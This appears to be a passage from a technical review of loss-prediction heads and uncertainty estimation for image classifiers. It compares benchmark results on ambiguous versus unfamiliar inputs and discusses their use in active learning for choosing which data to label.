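Heads worked best when the training and test images had a similar resolution. When the researchers shrank the Flair test images more than eightfold, heads trained on low-resolution images began to outperform the others. Merging BigEarthNet's 19 classes into five did not generally hurt performance, and it helped the two smaller networks. More classes therefore don't always improve transfer, and the gain from ImageNet-21k may have come from its wider range of images.

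Kondylatos and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict the losses of other models, trained separately for each new task. They removed the most uncertain images step by step and checked whether the average loss on the rest fell. It generally did, but on Flair it fell only after they redefined an image's loss as that of its worst pixel instead of the average over its pixels. It is reasonable to flag an image with one difficult area, but they chose this definition after seeing the first result, so it needs a new test.

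They addressed this by mapping uncertainty across the image. A vision transformer computes a separate vector for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and they fed these vectors into the head one at a time, without retraining it. The resulting maps showed high uncertainty over snow and cloud but did not always match the actual errors. The study compares training data, not methods, so it provides no new evidence on how well loss prediction performs against competing methods.

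### Newer probabilistic embeddings

Some later work on probabilistic embeddings restores what the 2023 benchmark left out. Jeong, Kim and Hero, in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, add a variational penalty to InfoNCE. The penalty measures how far each image's distribution is from an even spread over the sphere, so it grows as the network becomes more certain. The InfoNCE loss counteracts this by discouraging overly wide distributions, which make it hard to pick out the right partner. The paper also applies the same idea to SupCon, a contrastive method that uses class labels.

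Much recent work concerns vision-language models such as CLIP, which place images and captions in one embedding space. These models can classify a picture by comparing it with each class name, so they can handle new classes without training on them. Matches between pictures and captions are often ambiguous, since one picture can fit many captions and vice versa.

Like the pretrained heads, many methods in this area train only a small model on the embeddings of a large frozen one. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces GroVE, which uses Gaussian processes to learn a simpler space shared by images and text. An ambiguous input has an uncertain position in that space, which widens its predicted distribution in the embedding space. GroVE's uncertainty score is the variance of this distribution, averaged over all dimensions. The earlier ProbVLM attaches a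 small network that predicts the shape of the distribution directly, and uses dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

These scores need care when the model classifies a picture, because the embedding of the class name is uncertain too. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026) notes that GroVE's code adds the picture's uncertainty to the predicted class's when deciding whether to abstain, but uses only the picture's when detecting unfamiliar inputs. The paper compares its own method with four others, all of which fit a probabilistic model to the same frozen embeddings. The shared embeddings make the comparison among these methods fair, but it omits loss-predicting heads, which predict a single number rather than a distribution.

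*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) estimates how common each embedding is and treats rare ones as uncertain. The weakest step in its reasoning is an assumption about how contrastive training arranges embeddings, which the paper acknowledges is empirical. Rarity also differs from expected loss, because unusual images can be easy to classify and common ones hard.

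*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) fits a distribution to the image embeddings of each class and scores a new image by how typical it is of the class the model predicts. With ten labelled images per class, it outperformed the other methods it was compared with on ImageNet. The strongest of those, TrustVLM, also compares an image with others of its predicted class but uses only their average embedding, so the improvement suggests that the shape of each class's distribution is informative. The method can still give a high uncertainty score to an unusual image that the model classified correctly, such as the odd-looking wooden spoon in one of the paper's examples.

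## Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A cat-or-dog classifier can fail on a photograph because it is too blurry for anyone to identify the animal, or because it shows a hairless breed that never appeared in the training data. If the expected loss is the same in both cases, an ideal loss-predicting head would give both photographs the same score, since it predicts the total risk. Trained heads seem to react to ambiguity much more reliably than to unfamiliarity, though experiments don't separate the two cleanly.

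### Why the head gets no signal far from its training data

Apart from the noise in individual losses, which the head cannot change, training with squared error minimises

∫ p(x) · (u(x) − R(f, x))² dx

where p(x) is the density of the inputs the head trains on. Where p(x) is zero, u(x) can take any value without affecting the objective. Nothing pushes the score up there, and the head's output depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

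Suppose a head reads one feature, z, which lies between 0 and 1 in training, and the average loss falls linearly from 0.6 at z = 0 to 0.1 at z = 1. The line u = 0.6 − 0.5z, where u is the predicted loss, fits perfectly. The main model was not trained on inputs like z = −3 or z = 3, but the line gives very different predictions for them. At z = −3 it predicts a loss of 2.1, which indicates high uncertainty. At z = 3 it predicts −0.9, or about zero if the head keeps its output positive, which indicates near certainty.

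The embedding can also hide the fact that an input is unfamiliar. If the main model gives a fox an embedding like a dog's, the head will give it a dog's score. The log loss for a fox is also undefined, because neither "cat" nor "dog" is the correct label. Someone who wants the head to give foxes a high score has to choose a target for them, as Lahlou and colleagues did for unfamiliar classes.

A head can learn something about the main model's ignorance of inputs that are rare but present in the data. For example, if the classifier does badly on the few night-time photographs in the data, their held-out losses will be high, and the head can learn to predict high losses for such photographs.

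### Scores on ambiguous images

The most direct evidence about ambiguity comes from the pretrained heads that Kirchhof and colleagues released in 2024. They tested a head on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, using a second set of labels in which annotators could give an unclear image several labels or none. The head had not been trained on these images or labels. It gave a randomly chosen ambiguous image a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one about 70% of the time (AUROC 0.701).

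They also damaged pictures of birds, cars and products from collections that the head had not trained on. They blurred them, covered parts with grey boxes, zoomed in strongly and added random noise. All four changes raised the scores, and stronger damage raised them more. The head's training had included zooming, in the form of random crops, but not the other three changes.

The 2023 benchmark supports the same conclusion. Kirchhof and colleagues used five collections with several labels per image to measure how closely each model's uncertainty scores followed the disagreement among annotators. Models whose scores followed it more closely tended to have a higher R-AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A good transfer score, such as the one loss prediction achieved, therefore probably depends a lot on recognising ambiguous images.

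The experiment with damaged pictures is weaker evidence than it looks, because blur both removes information, which raises the risk of even the best possible classifier, and makes a picture unlike the training data. In the benchmark of nineteen methods described below, Mucsányi and colleagues used corrupted images, including blurred and noisy ones, to test for *epistemic* uncertainty. The two teams share two members, but one interpreted a rising score on a blurry picture as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty and the other as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

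Mild corruption helps distinguish the explanations. Mucsányi and colleagues assume that people would still label an image the same way at the second of five levels of corruption, although model accuracy on ImageNet has fallen by 27% at that level. If they are right, the ambiguity has not changed and all the added risk is excess risk. Some of the rise that Kirchhof and colleagues observed could have the same cause.

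### Familiar and unfamiliar collections

Kirchhof and colleagues looked for epistemic uncertainty by comparing the head's scores on its training images with its scores on the unseen collections. The AUROC for distinguishing the two sets by score was 0.503 ± 0.004, no better than guessing. They concluded that the head captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty.

They consider this an advantage because people will use a pretrained head only on new collections, where every image is unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity raised all the scores, it could hide the differences between clear and ambiguous images.

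The result shows that the head is no use for detecting new data of this kind, but the scores could still contain excess risk. Product photographs may be clearer than the average ImageNet picture, and their lower ambiguity could cancel a rise due to unfamiliarity. The new collections were also not very different from ImageNet-21k, which contains plenty of birds, cars and household objects. On satellite images, which are much more different, Kondylatos and colleagues found that heads trained on ImageNet mostly ranked errors worse than guessing, as one might expect when a head is extrapolating.

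The 2023 benchmark includes a similar test, called out-of-distribution detection, for all eleven of its methods. Kirchhof and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures with equal numbers from each new collection and checked whether the new pictures had higher uncertainty scores. Loss prediction and other methods that predict a variance did worse than methods based on class entropy. InfoNCE, scored by the length of the embedding, reached an AUROC of 0.73.

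This is probably because these networks give shorter embeddings to images with fewer features they recognise. InfoNCE doesn't train them to do this, because its loss ignores the length of the embedding. Class entropy also reflects this length, rising as the embedding gets shorter. Suppose a cat's embedding leads to raw class outputs of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The probabilities are then 0.982 and 0.018, and the entropy is 0.09 nats. An embedding in the same direction but a quarter as long gives outputs of 1 and 0 (ignoring constant terms), probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and an entropy of 0.58 nats. At length zero, the entropy reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats.

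A loss-predicting head takes the same embedding as input and could learn that short embeddings tend to have high losses. But it would have to learn this from familiar images and extrapolate it correctly to unfamiliar ones, whereas the formula for class probabilities guarantees high entropy for embeddings near the origin. Even so, an unfamiliar image with a long embedding can get a confident prediction.

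Many systems receive a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so Kirchhof and colleagues also computed the R-AUROC on the combined collections. The methods ranked mostly as they had at detecting unfamiliar data, not as they had at ranking errors within the new collections. SNGP and HET-XL, which had done reasonably well at both tasks, also did well on the combined collections.

A score that only detects unfamiliar images can still predict errors on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Suppose the nearest neighbour is wrong for 20% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A score of 1 for every unfamiliar image and 0 for every familiar one ranks nothing within either group, but its R-AUROC on the mixture is 0.71. The best method in the transfer test reached only 0.569 within the new collections. Someone who expects such a mixture should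 therefore not choose a method by its transfer score alone.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Mucsányi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that includes such heads. Of their nineteen methods, the two relevant here are correctness prediction and loss prediction with squared error. Correctness prediction uses a head that outputs the probability that the predicted class is right, and takes one minus that probability as the uncertainty score. In the terms of the first section, it predicts the zero-one loss.

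They trained each head together with its classifier, so the conflict over shared layers may have made both perform worse. For ImageNet-1k they trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for another 50 epochs, and for CIFAR-10 they trained a different network from scratch. They ran each method five times, using the settings whose scores best detected errors on validation images. One of the nineteen methods, DUQ, was too unstable for ImageNet.

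The table gives the main results on ImageNet. The last column shows how similarly the methods ranked on CIFAR-10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Mahalanobis is a distance score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

| Task | Results on ImageNet | Rank correlation with CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors (AUROC) | Most methods within 0.014 of the plain classifier | 0.515 |
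| Abstaining (average accuracy over all coverages) | Above 0.91 for every method except Mahalanobis | 0.531 |
| Calibration error | Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation far better than the plain classifier | 0.610 |
| Matching annotator disagreement (rank correlation) | Almost all methods between 0.37 and 0.46 | 0.084 |
| Detecting corrupted images (AUROC) | Mahalanobis best at the corruption level it trained on | 0.368 |

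Neither head stood out at detecting errors on ImageNet. Only two evidential methods did better, and only Mahalanobis could not tell right answers from wrong ones. This is disappointing for correctness prediction in particular, because its head is trained specifically to detect errors. The result fits the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues, which implies that a head can add little when the classifier's own probabilities are already good.

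Abstention left even less room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.99, largely because the classifiers made so few mistakes. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which treats the final layer's weights as uncertain, did well on calibration. Both used held-out images to adjust their probabilities, but they only matched the plain classifier at ranking errors. A correctness head can be tested for calibration directly because it outputs a probability, while a predicted log loss must first be converted to one.

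The heads' results varied most between datasets when the task was to predict annotator disagreement. Loss prediction tracked disagreement less closely than the plain classifier did on ImageNet, but was among the best methods on CIFAR-10. Correctness prediction was the best method on CIFAR-10 on average, and its results varied little between runs. Both heads were trained with one label per image, so their training data contained no examples of annotators disagreeing.

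Mucsányi and colleagues explain this by saying that ambiguity is the main factor in whether a network is right on familiar images. But this should also apply to ImageNet, where loss prediction did poorly. They also note that the two sets of labels came from slightly different procedures. The rank correlation between the data sets was only 0.084, so a method's success on CIFAR-10 is almost no help in predicting how it will do on ImageNet. Nine of the thirteen measures had a rank correlation of 0.5 or less.

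When ImageNet images were corrupted at the strongest level, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed for any method except Mahalanobis. The heads therefore still separated wrong predictions from correct ones about as well on images unlike their training data. On CIFAR-10, corruption worsened both accuracy and error detection. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much greater variety may explain the difference.

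Another measurement suggests that such scores capture more than ambiguity. For a single network, the benchmark's "bias" term is the excess risk, calculated by treating the annotators' label proportions as the true odds. On ImageNet, most methods' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with this term, about twice their correlation with annotator disagreement.

Part of that gap comes from how the two quantities are measured. When all annotators agree, the entropy of their labels is zero, so the whole log loss counts as excess risk. If the classifier is also right, its loss is −ln of its highest probability, so any score based on that probability will rank these images well by excess risk. The many images with zero entropy also produce ties, which limit the correlation with disagreement. The comparison still shows that a score can correlate with both excess risk and disagreement.

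### Unfamiliarity is not excess risk

Researchers usually test epistemic uncertainty by checking whether a score detects unfamiliar data. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that this tests something else. The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio

p_new(x) / p_train(x)

where p_new is the density of the unfamiliar inputs and p_train that of the familiar ones. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio contains neither the loss nor the main model's prediction. A cat in an unusual setting can have a high ratio and still be easy to classify.

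They illustrate this with a curve for which they know every quantity exactly. One region of the curve oscillates quickly, another has few training points, and a third is very noisy. The best detector of unfamiliar data selects the region with few points. A rule that minimises total risk rejects the noisy region, and one that minimises excess risk rejects the places where the fitted curve is wrong. An ideal loss-predicting head outputs the total risk, so using it to reject inputs would reject the noisy region.

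Their alternative is to measure the excess risk itself, which they call regret. This requires test data with many labels per input:

1. Treat the proportions of the annotators' labels as the true probabilities.
2. Compute the main model's excess risk on each image.
3. Accept images in order of uncertainty score, starting with the lowest, and record the average excess risk of the accepted images at every coverage.
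4. Average over all coverages, and rescale so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1.

Suppose 25 of 50 annotators see a cat in one picture and 25 see a dog, and the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. The risk is 0.693 nats and the excess risk is zero. In a second picture, all 50 annotators see a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.6. The risk is 0.511 nats, all of it excess. An ideal head predicts the risk, so it ranks the first picture higher, but a head scores better on this test if it ranks the second higher.

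Paplhám and colleagues applied the test to fourteen uncertainty methods. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the methods' ranking on excess risk was almost unrelated to their ranking at detecting unfamiliar data. The rank correlation was 0.18 for unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for very different ones. Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain this, because the rankings on excess risk from two runs correlated at 0.93. On a set of faces labelled by apparent age, however, the rankings on excess risk and detection correlated moderately, at 0.64 and 0.47.

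Abstention and excess risk ranked the methods in nearly the same order on CIFAR-10H, with a correlation of 0.96, because total risk and excess risk rank the images there almost identically (0.99). For the median method, about 69% of the total risk was excess risk. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that ambiguity accounts for most errors on CIFAR-10, although the two studies used different networks. A head could do well on this data set by following ambiguity, excess risk or their sum, and it would be hard to tell which from a ranking test.

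The same problem affects a test that Mucsányi and colleagues used. They found that twelve methods that estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately all produced estimates with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 between the two on ImageNet. They concluded that the methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can also be correlated, and measure a correlation of 0.87 between them on CIFAR-10H.

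The objection is strong for CIFAR-10, where Mucsányi and colleagues found that the true components are hard to separate, but it is weaker for ImageNet. They estimated the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at 0.45 or less, using annotators' labels for the aleatoric part and the methods' own disagreement for the epistemic part. Given that estimate, a correlation of 0.78 or more still looks like a failure.

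Measuring excess risk has its own difficulties. If 2% of people would call a picture a dog and the rest a cat, there is a 36% chance that fifty annotators all call it a cat, so some ambiguity goes unnoticed. Annotators may also disagree because they don't know dog breeds, even when the picture is unambiguous. The choice of loss affects how the methods rank, and on CIFAR-10H their rankings under two different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

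The test also covers only images that have a correct label distribution, which on CIFAR-10H are ordinary test images. It therefore cannot show how a score behaves when a cat-or-dog classifier is given a picture of a fox. Detecting unfamiliar data is a poor test of how well a score measures excess risk, but it is a fair test for someone who needs to flag inputs like the fox.

### Adding a distance or density score

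The natural remedy is to leave ambiguity to one score and unfamiliarity to another. The Mahalanobis method supplies the second by measuring how far an embedding lies from those of the training classes:

1. Compute the average embedding μ of each class, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how embeddings vary around these averages.
2. For a new embedding e, compute (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ) for each class.
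3. Use the smallest of these values as the score.

The covariance matrix scales each deviation relative to the feature's normal variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first and 25 in the second. The version in the benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues first adjusts the input slightly to make the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs clearer, then computes the score at several layers. It learns how to weight the layers from a mixture of clean and corrupted images.

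On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score was unrelated to annotator disagreement, which is useful for telling unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Its rank correlation with the plain classifier's uncertainty was 0.15, so the two scores contain largely separate information. Mucsányi and colleagues consider such pairs a promising way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A loss-predicting head could replace the classifier in the pair.

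Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) measures unfamiliarity and ambiguity separately. It fits a Gaussian to each class's embeddings and treats inputs in sparse regions as unfamiliar, and it uses the entropy of the class probabilities to measure ambiguity. It also constrains the network's layers so that different inputs keep different embeddings, which should make the network less likely to embed an unfamiliar animal, such as a fox, among the dogs.

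Adding the two scores works badly because the density term is usually much larger than the entropy and dominates the sum. Using two thresholds is simpler. A system can first send a person every input that is far from the training data, then use the predicted loss to decide about the rest. This way it doesn't rely on the loss-prediction head for inputs where the head has no basis for its output.

The benchmark results suggest that the detector may not work reliably. DDU's density was the worst of all the methods at detecting corrupted ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 0.675. Mahalanobis was the best at the second level of corruption, which it had trained on, but ensembles overtook it at the third, and it did worse than the plain classifier at the fourth and fifth.

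Familiar inputs call for a different combination. Paplhám and colleagues prove that when a system must limit both the total risk and the excess risk of the answers it gives, the best rule sets a threshold on

(1 − λ) · aleatoric part + λ · excess risk

with λ between ½ and 1. If u is an accurate predicted loss and a is the aleatoric part, the excess risk is u − a, and the expression becomes λu − (2λ − 1)a. At λ = ½ this is half the predicted loss, so the head is enough by itself. At λ = 1 it is u − a, the difference that DEUP computes. In between, the system subtracts only part of the ambiguity.

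Current estimates are too poor for combining them to help much. For the median method, the best weighted sum of its two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than the better estimate alone, on two collections where total risk and excess risk rank images differently. DEUP's other idea, giving the error predictor a density feature as an input, avoids choosing weights by hand. But the predictor can learn what low density means only if it is trained on losses from some inputs in sparse regions.

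## Choosing which data to label

A predicted loss can also be used in active learning, where people use a score computed by a model to choose which examples to label next. They hope to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, because unlabelled images are often plentiful while labels are expensive, especially if a radiologist has to provide them. Yoo and Kweon designed their loss-predicting head for this purpose, reasoning that the model would learn the most from the examples with the highest losses.

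### The labelling cycle

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Pick K examples at random from the unlabelled pool and have people label them.
2. Train the main model and the head on the labelled examples.
3. Use the head to predict the loss on the examples still in the pool.
4. Have people label the K examples with the highest predicted losses.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model is good enough or the money runs out.

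K was 1,000 in all three experiments. In two of them, the head scored only a random sample of the pool in each round, 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for body poses. The highest-scoring images in a large pool often resemble each other, and sampling first leaves fewer of these similar images to choose from. It also makes the selection less strict, since 1,000 images are the top 2% of 50,000 but the top 10% of 10,000.

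Yoo and Kweon compared the head with random selection and two other methods. One selects the images for which the model's output has the highest entropy. The other, core-set, repeatedly picks the image whose embedding is furthest from that of its nearest labelled image, so that the labelled images cover the whole pool. The table gives the scores after the last round, averaged over five runs for CIFAR-10 and three for the other tasks. The last column gives the same networks' approximate scores when trained with every label.

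| Task and measure | Random | Entropy | Core-set | Predicted loss | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 87.6% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| PASCAL VOC object detection, mean average precision | 71.2% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 77.4% |
| MPII body poses, joints located correctly | 78.6% | 79.0% | 79.9% | 80.5% | 87.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the head beat entropy by only 0.4 points, although it ranked 90.7% of test pairs correctly by loss. The squared-error version did worse at both ranking and selection. The lead over entropy was larger for object detection (1.2 points) and pose estimation (1.5 points). An object detector's loss depends on whether it drew the box in the right place, which its class probabilities don't measure. For pose estimation, the predicted loss correlated with the actual loss at 0.68, compared with 0.45 for entropy.

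The networks in this comparison differed in how they were trained as well as in which images they had, because the head's gradients also changed the main model for part of the training. A cleaner test would attach the head to every network, including the one trained on random images.

### Choosing inputs unlike the labelled set

Sinha, Ebrahimi and Darrell (2019), in *Variational Adversarial Active Learning*, took a different approach, which ignores the main model entirely. Their method, VAAL, looks for images unlike those that already have labels. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short, slightly random code and reconstructs the image from it:

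1. Train the autoencoder on labelled and unlabelled images together.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell from an image's code whether the image has a label. It should output 1 for labelled images and 0 for the rest.
3. At the same time, train the autoencoder to fool the discriminator into treating every image as labelled.
4. Have people label the images with the lowest discriminator outputs.

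If the labelled set has no night-time photographs, the codes of unlabelled night-time photographs should differ noticeably from those of the labelled photographs, and VAAL will select the night-time ones even if the main model already handles them well.

Sinha and colleagues started with labels for 10% of each data set and added 5% per round. With 40% of the labels, VAAL reached 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as core-set. On ImageNet, it reached 48.6% with 256,000 labelled images, while core-set and an ensemble needed almost 32,000 more to match it. Sinha and colleagues did not compare VAAL with loss prediction.

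VAAL's third step works against its fourth. If the autoencoder fools the discriminator completely, the discriminator's outputs carry no information about which images to label. *Task-Aware Variational Adversarial Active Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2020) reports that this nearly happened in the last round of one experiment, where the outputs were so similar that VAAL was selecting almost at random.

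Their own method, TA-VAAL, adds predicted losses to VAAL. It trains a head on pairs of images with the penalty

ln(1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

where image i has the higher loss. This replaces the fixed margin of Yoo and Kweon with a smooth penalty that shrinks as the gap between the scores grows. The head's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes an extra input to the discriminator and to the part of the autoencoder that reconstructs images. TA-VAAL still selects the images with the lowest discriminator outputs, but these now depend on the predicted loss too.

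Kim and colleagues illustrated the difference with 550 artificial points in two crescent-shaped classes, one ten times as large as the other. Loss prediction selected points near the boundary between the classes, but in clumps. VAAL selected points that were spread out, but many were far from the boundary, where the labels were easy to guess. TA-VAAL selected points that were both spread out and near the boundary.

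On CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 per round, loss prediction did worse than random selection in the early rounds but well in the later ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the loss-prediction head had too few labelled images to learn from. Memorisation of such a small training set may have made this worse. VAAL, which had far fewer labels than in its original tests, did about as well as random selection. TA-VAAL did best in every round. Core-set came close but took 7.5 times as long to select each image.

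Loss prediction also had trouble with unbalanced data. When half the classes had a hundredth as many images as the others, its early selections came from too few classes, and its accuracy at 2,000 labels was low. TA-VAAL selected more evenly across classes, but some of its advantage comes from the new penalty alone. On a less unbalanced version of the data, a head trained with that penalty and no autoencoder did much better in the later rounds than the original head.

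### Ranking a whole list

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Rank for Active Learning*, replaced pairs with lists. They train the head to put a whole batch of images in the right order by loss. The measure they want to maximise is Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of images and dᵢ is the difference between an image's predicted and actual rank. If the head swaps the last two of three images, the differences are 0, 1 and 1, and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

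Ranks can't be used directly in training because a small change in a score usually leaves its rank unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Li and colleagues first train a separate network to convert lists of random numbers into approximate ranks. They then freeze this network, pass the head's outputs through it, and minimise the squared difference from the true ranks.

They also keep the head's gradients out of the main model, so any advantage over random selection must come from the choice of images. The table gives their results after the last round, averaged over five runs. "Pairwise" is Yoo and Kweon's method.

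| Task | Random | Entropy | Core-set | VAAL | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 87.72% | 90.64% | 89.47% | 87.11% | 90.45% | 90.95% |
| CelebA faces, male or female, accuracy | 90.67% | 92.25% | 91.02% | 89.29% | 91.11% | 91.76% |
| MPII body poses, joints located correctly | 67.41% | 67.08% | 68.53% | – | 68.27% | 69.37% |
| Crowd counting, average error in people (lower is better) | 11.28 | 15.04 | 10.98 | – | 10.73 | 10.43 |

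The listwise head beat the pairwise one on all four tasks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the first three. It ranked images by loss only slightly better, at least by the end. In the last round on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between its predicted losses and the actual losses on test images was 0.977, compared with 0.971 for the pairwise head.

The results for entropy, which fit the theory of self-entropy, matter more for deciding whether to train a head. Without any extra training, entropy beat the pairwise head on both classification tasks and the listwise head on one of them. It did worse than random selection on pose estimation and crowd counting because those models don't output class probabilities, so the entropy has to be improvised from their heatmaps.

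VAAL did worse than random selection on both classification tasks. Li and colleagues used the official code with its default settings on CIFAR-10, so better settings might have helped.

### Re-tests under equal training conditions

Scores from different active-learning papers are hard to compare. *An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (2022) lists the settings that ten methods used on CIFAR-10. Loss prediction started with 2% of the labels and trained for 200 epochs, while VAAL started with 10%, trained for 100 epochs and reported results from the model that did best on validation images. Such differences can affect accuracy more than the choice of images to label. VAAL originally reached 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 labels, but random selection reached 87.7% with about half as many in tests by Li and colleagues, who used a different network and training procedure.

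In *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022) reimplemented 19 methods, including random selection, and tested them all on a ResNet-18 without pretraining, running each experiment three times. Their main measure is the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of labels, which is roughly the average accuracy over the whole labeling process. The table gives this average for four methods, followed by two final accuracies.

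| Data set | Random | Entropy | VAAL | Predicted loss | Predicted loss, final | Plain network, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.830 | 0.760 | 0.847 | 0.912 |
| EMNIST letters and digits | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.564 | 0.647 | 0.868 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.874 | 0.945 | 0.919 |
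| PneumoniaMNIST chest X-rays | 0.828 | 0.857 | 0.839 | 0.859 | 0.935 | 0.904 |

Loss prediction was far better than random selection on SVHN and far worse on EMNIST, where Zhan and colleagues tried many settings without success. They suggest that EMNIST has too many classes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because loss prediction had good final results on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, and averaged poorly on MNIST, which has only ten. Weak features early in training are a more likely cause. When Zhan and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the average on MNIST rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

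The good results don't show how good the head was at choosing images. On SVHN, the network with the head ended at 94.5%, while a plain network trained on all the labels reached 91.9%. The gaps were similar on CIFAR-10 (90.3% against 87.9%) and CIFAR-100 (63.7% against 60.6%). A well-chosen subset can occasionally slightly beat the full data set, but gaps this large suggest that the head, or something else about how its network was trained, improved the main model directly.

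VAAL performed about as well as random selection on most of these data sets. Simple scores based on the classifier's own probabilities generally beat random selection by one to three points on the standard image sets, and none was significantly better than the others. Zhan and colleagues conclude that better selection rules alone would bring little further improvement.

Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) had been even more sceptical in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*. They found that active-learning methods are sensitive to changes in training such as data augmentation, which adds distorted copies of the images. When they combined the methods with semi-supervised learning, which trains on the unlabelled images as well, accuracy rose a lot but the methods barely beat random selection. Someone with a large unlabelled pool may therefore gain more by training on it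 than by choosing carefully which part to label.

Later tests have only partly reproduced the early gains of loss prediction. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that it still beat random selection, by 2.7 points, but no longer beat selection by entropy. The case for it is stronger on regression tasks, though it has been tested much less there.

### Why a high loss can be a bad reason to buy a label

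A label is worth collecting if it lowers the model's loss on future inputs. The head instead predicts the model's current loss on one input, which can be high for reasons that more labels won't fix.

Suppose a pool contains 50 photographs so blurry that each is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and 50 clear photographs of a breed unfamiliar to the model. The model's expected loss is 0.693 nats on each blurry photograph and 0.6 on each clear one. If the budget covers 50 labels, choosing the photographs with the highest predicted loss would select all the blurry ones, even with a perfect loss predictor. The model's loss on such photographs would stay at 0.693 no matter how many were labeled. Random selection would label about 25 of the clear photographs, which could bring the model's loss on that breed close to zero. Ranking by excess risk, which DEUP estimates, would put the clear photographs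 first.

Noise can also distort what the model learns. *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2023) analyses a learner that sees inputs one at a time and requests each label with a probability that rises with the expected loss R. If the probability is proportional to R, ordinary gradient training minimises the average of ½R² instead of the average of R, because high-loss inputs turn up more often in training.

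For example, suppose a model must give the same prediction, f, for two equally common groups. In group A the outcome is always 0. In group B it averages 1, with a noise variance of 4. The expected squared losses are f² and (f − 1)² + 4. The average of these losses is lowest at f = 0.5, while the average of their squares is lowest at about f = 0.85. Selecting by loss pulls the prediction toward group B only because that group is noisy. Without the noise, both averages would be lowest at 0.5.

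Haimovich and colleagues obtain much stronger results when there is no noise. If a straight boundary separates two classes with a wide enough gap, their upper bound on the expected loss after n inputs falls in proportion to 1/n, while their upper bound on the number of labels grows only as √n. In this setting a perfect classifier exists, so a high loss always means the model has something to learn. The theory also assumes unbiased estimates of the expected loss, which a trained predictor may not supply. Even so, they report that Meta uses loss-based selection at scale to train classifiers that detect integrity violations.

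Annotators' mistakes also weaken other selection methods. Sinha and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in CIFAR-100 with those of similar classes. As the share of wrong labels rose, the results of both VAAL and core-set moved closer to those of random selection.

Near-duplicates also waste labels. If a pool contains 300 almost identical frames from one difficult video, they all get about the same high score. Labelling five might teach the model to handle the rest, but the head scores the pool only once per round, so the annotators can end up labelling all 300. Scoring only a random fifth of the pool would leave about 60 of them. Yoo and Kweon acknowledge that their method selects examples without regard to their diversity.

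Smaller rounds should help because the model retrains more often, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that every method did slightly better on CIFAR-100 when adding 5% of the data per round instead of 10%, which they attribute to redundant images. Zhan and colleagues found that entropy performed similarly on CIFAR-10 with rounds of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images.

Even a real, fixable failure may be too rare to matter for average accuracy. The best evidence comes from Shukla and Ahmed, whose mathematical analysis of the ranking objective led them to design a head that responds to the sizes of the losses. They trained a pose model on one set of sports photographs, then let several methods select images from a harder set. The model located 43% of joints correctly on randomly selected images, 31% on those selected by Yoo and Kweon's head, and only 21% on those selected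 by the convolutional version of the new head, which was therefore the best at finding failures. But after five rounds of labelling and retraining, the test scores were 84.1%, 84.2% and 84.0% respectively.

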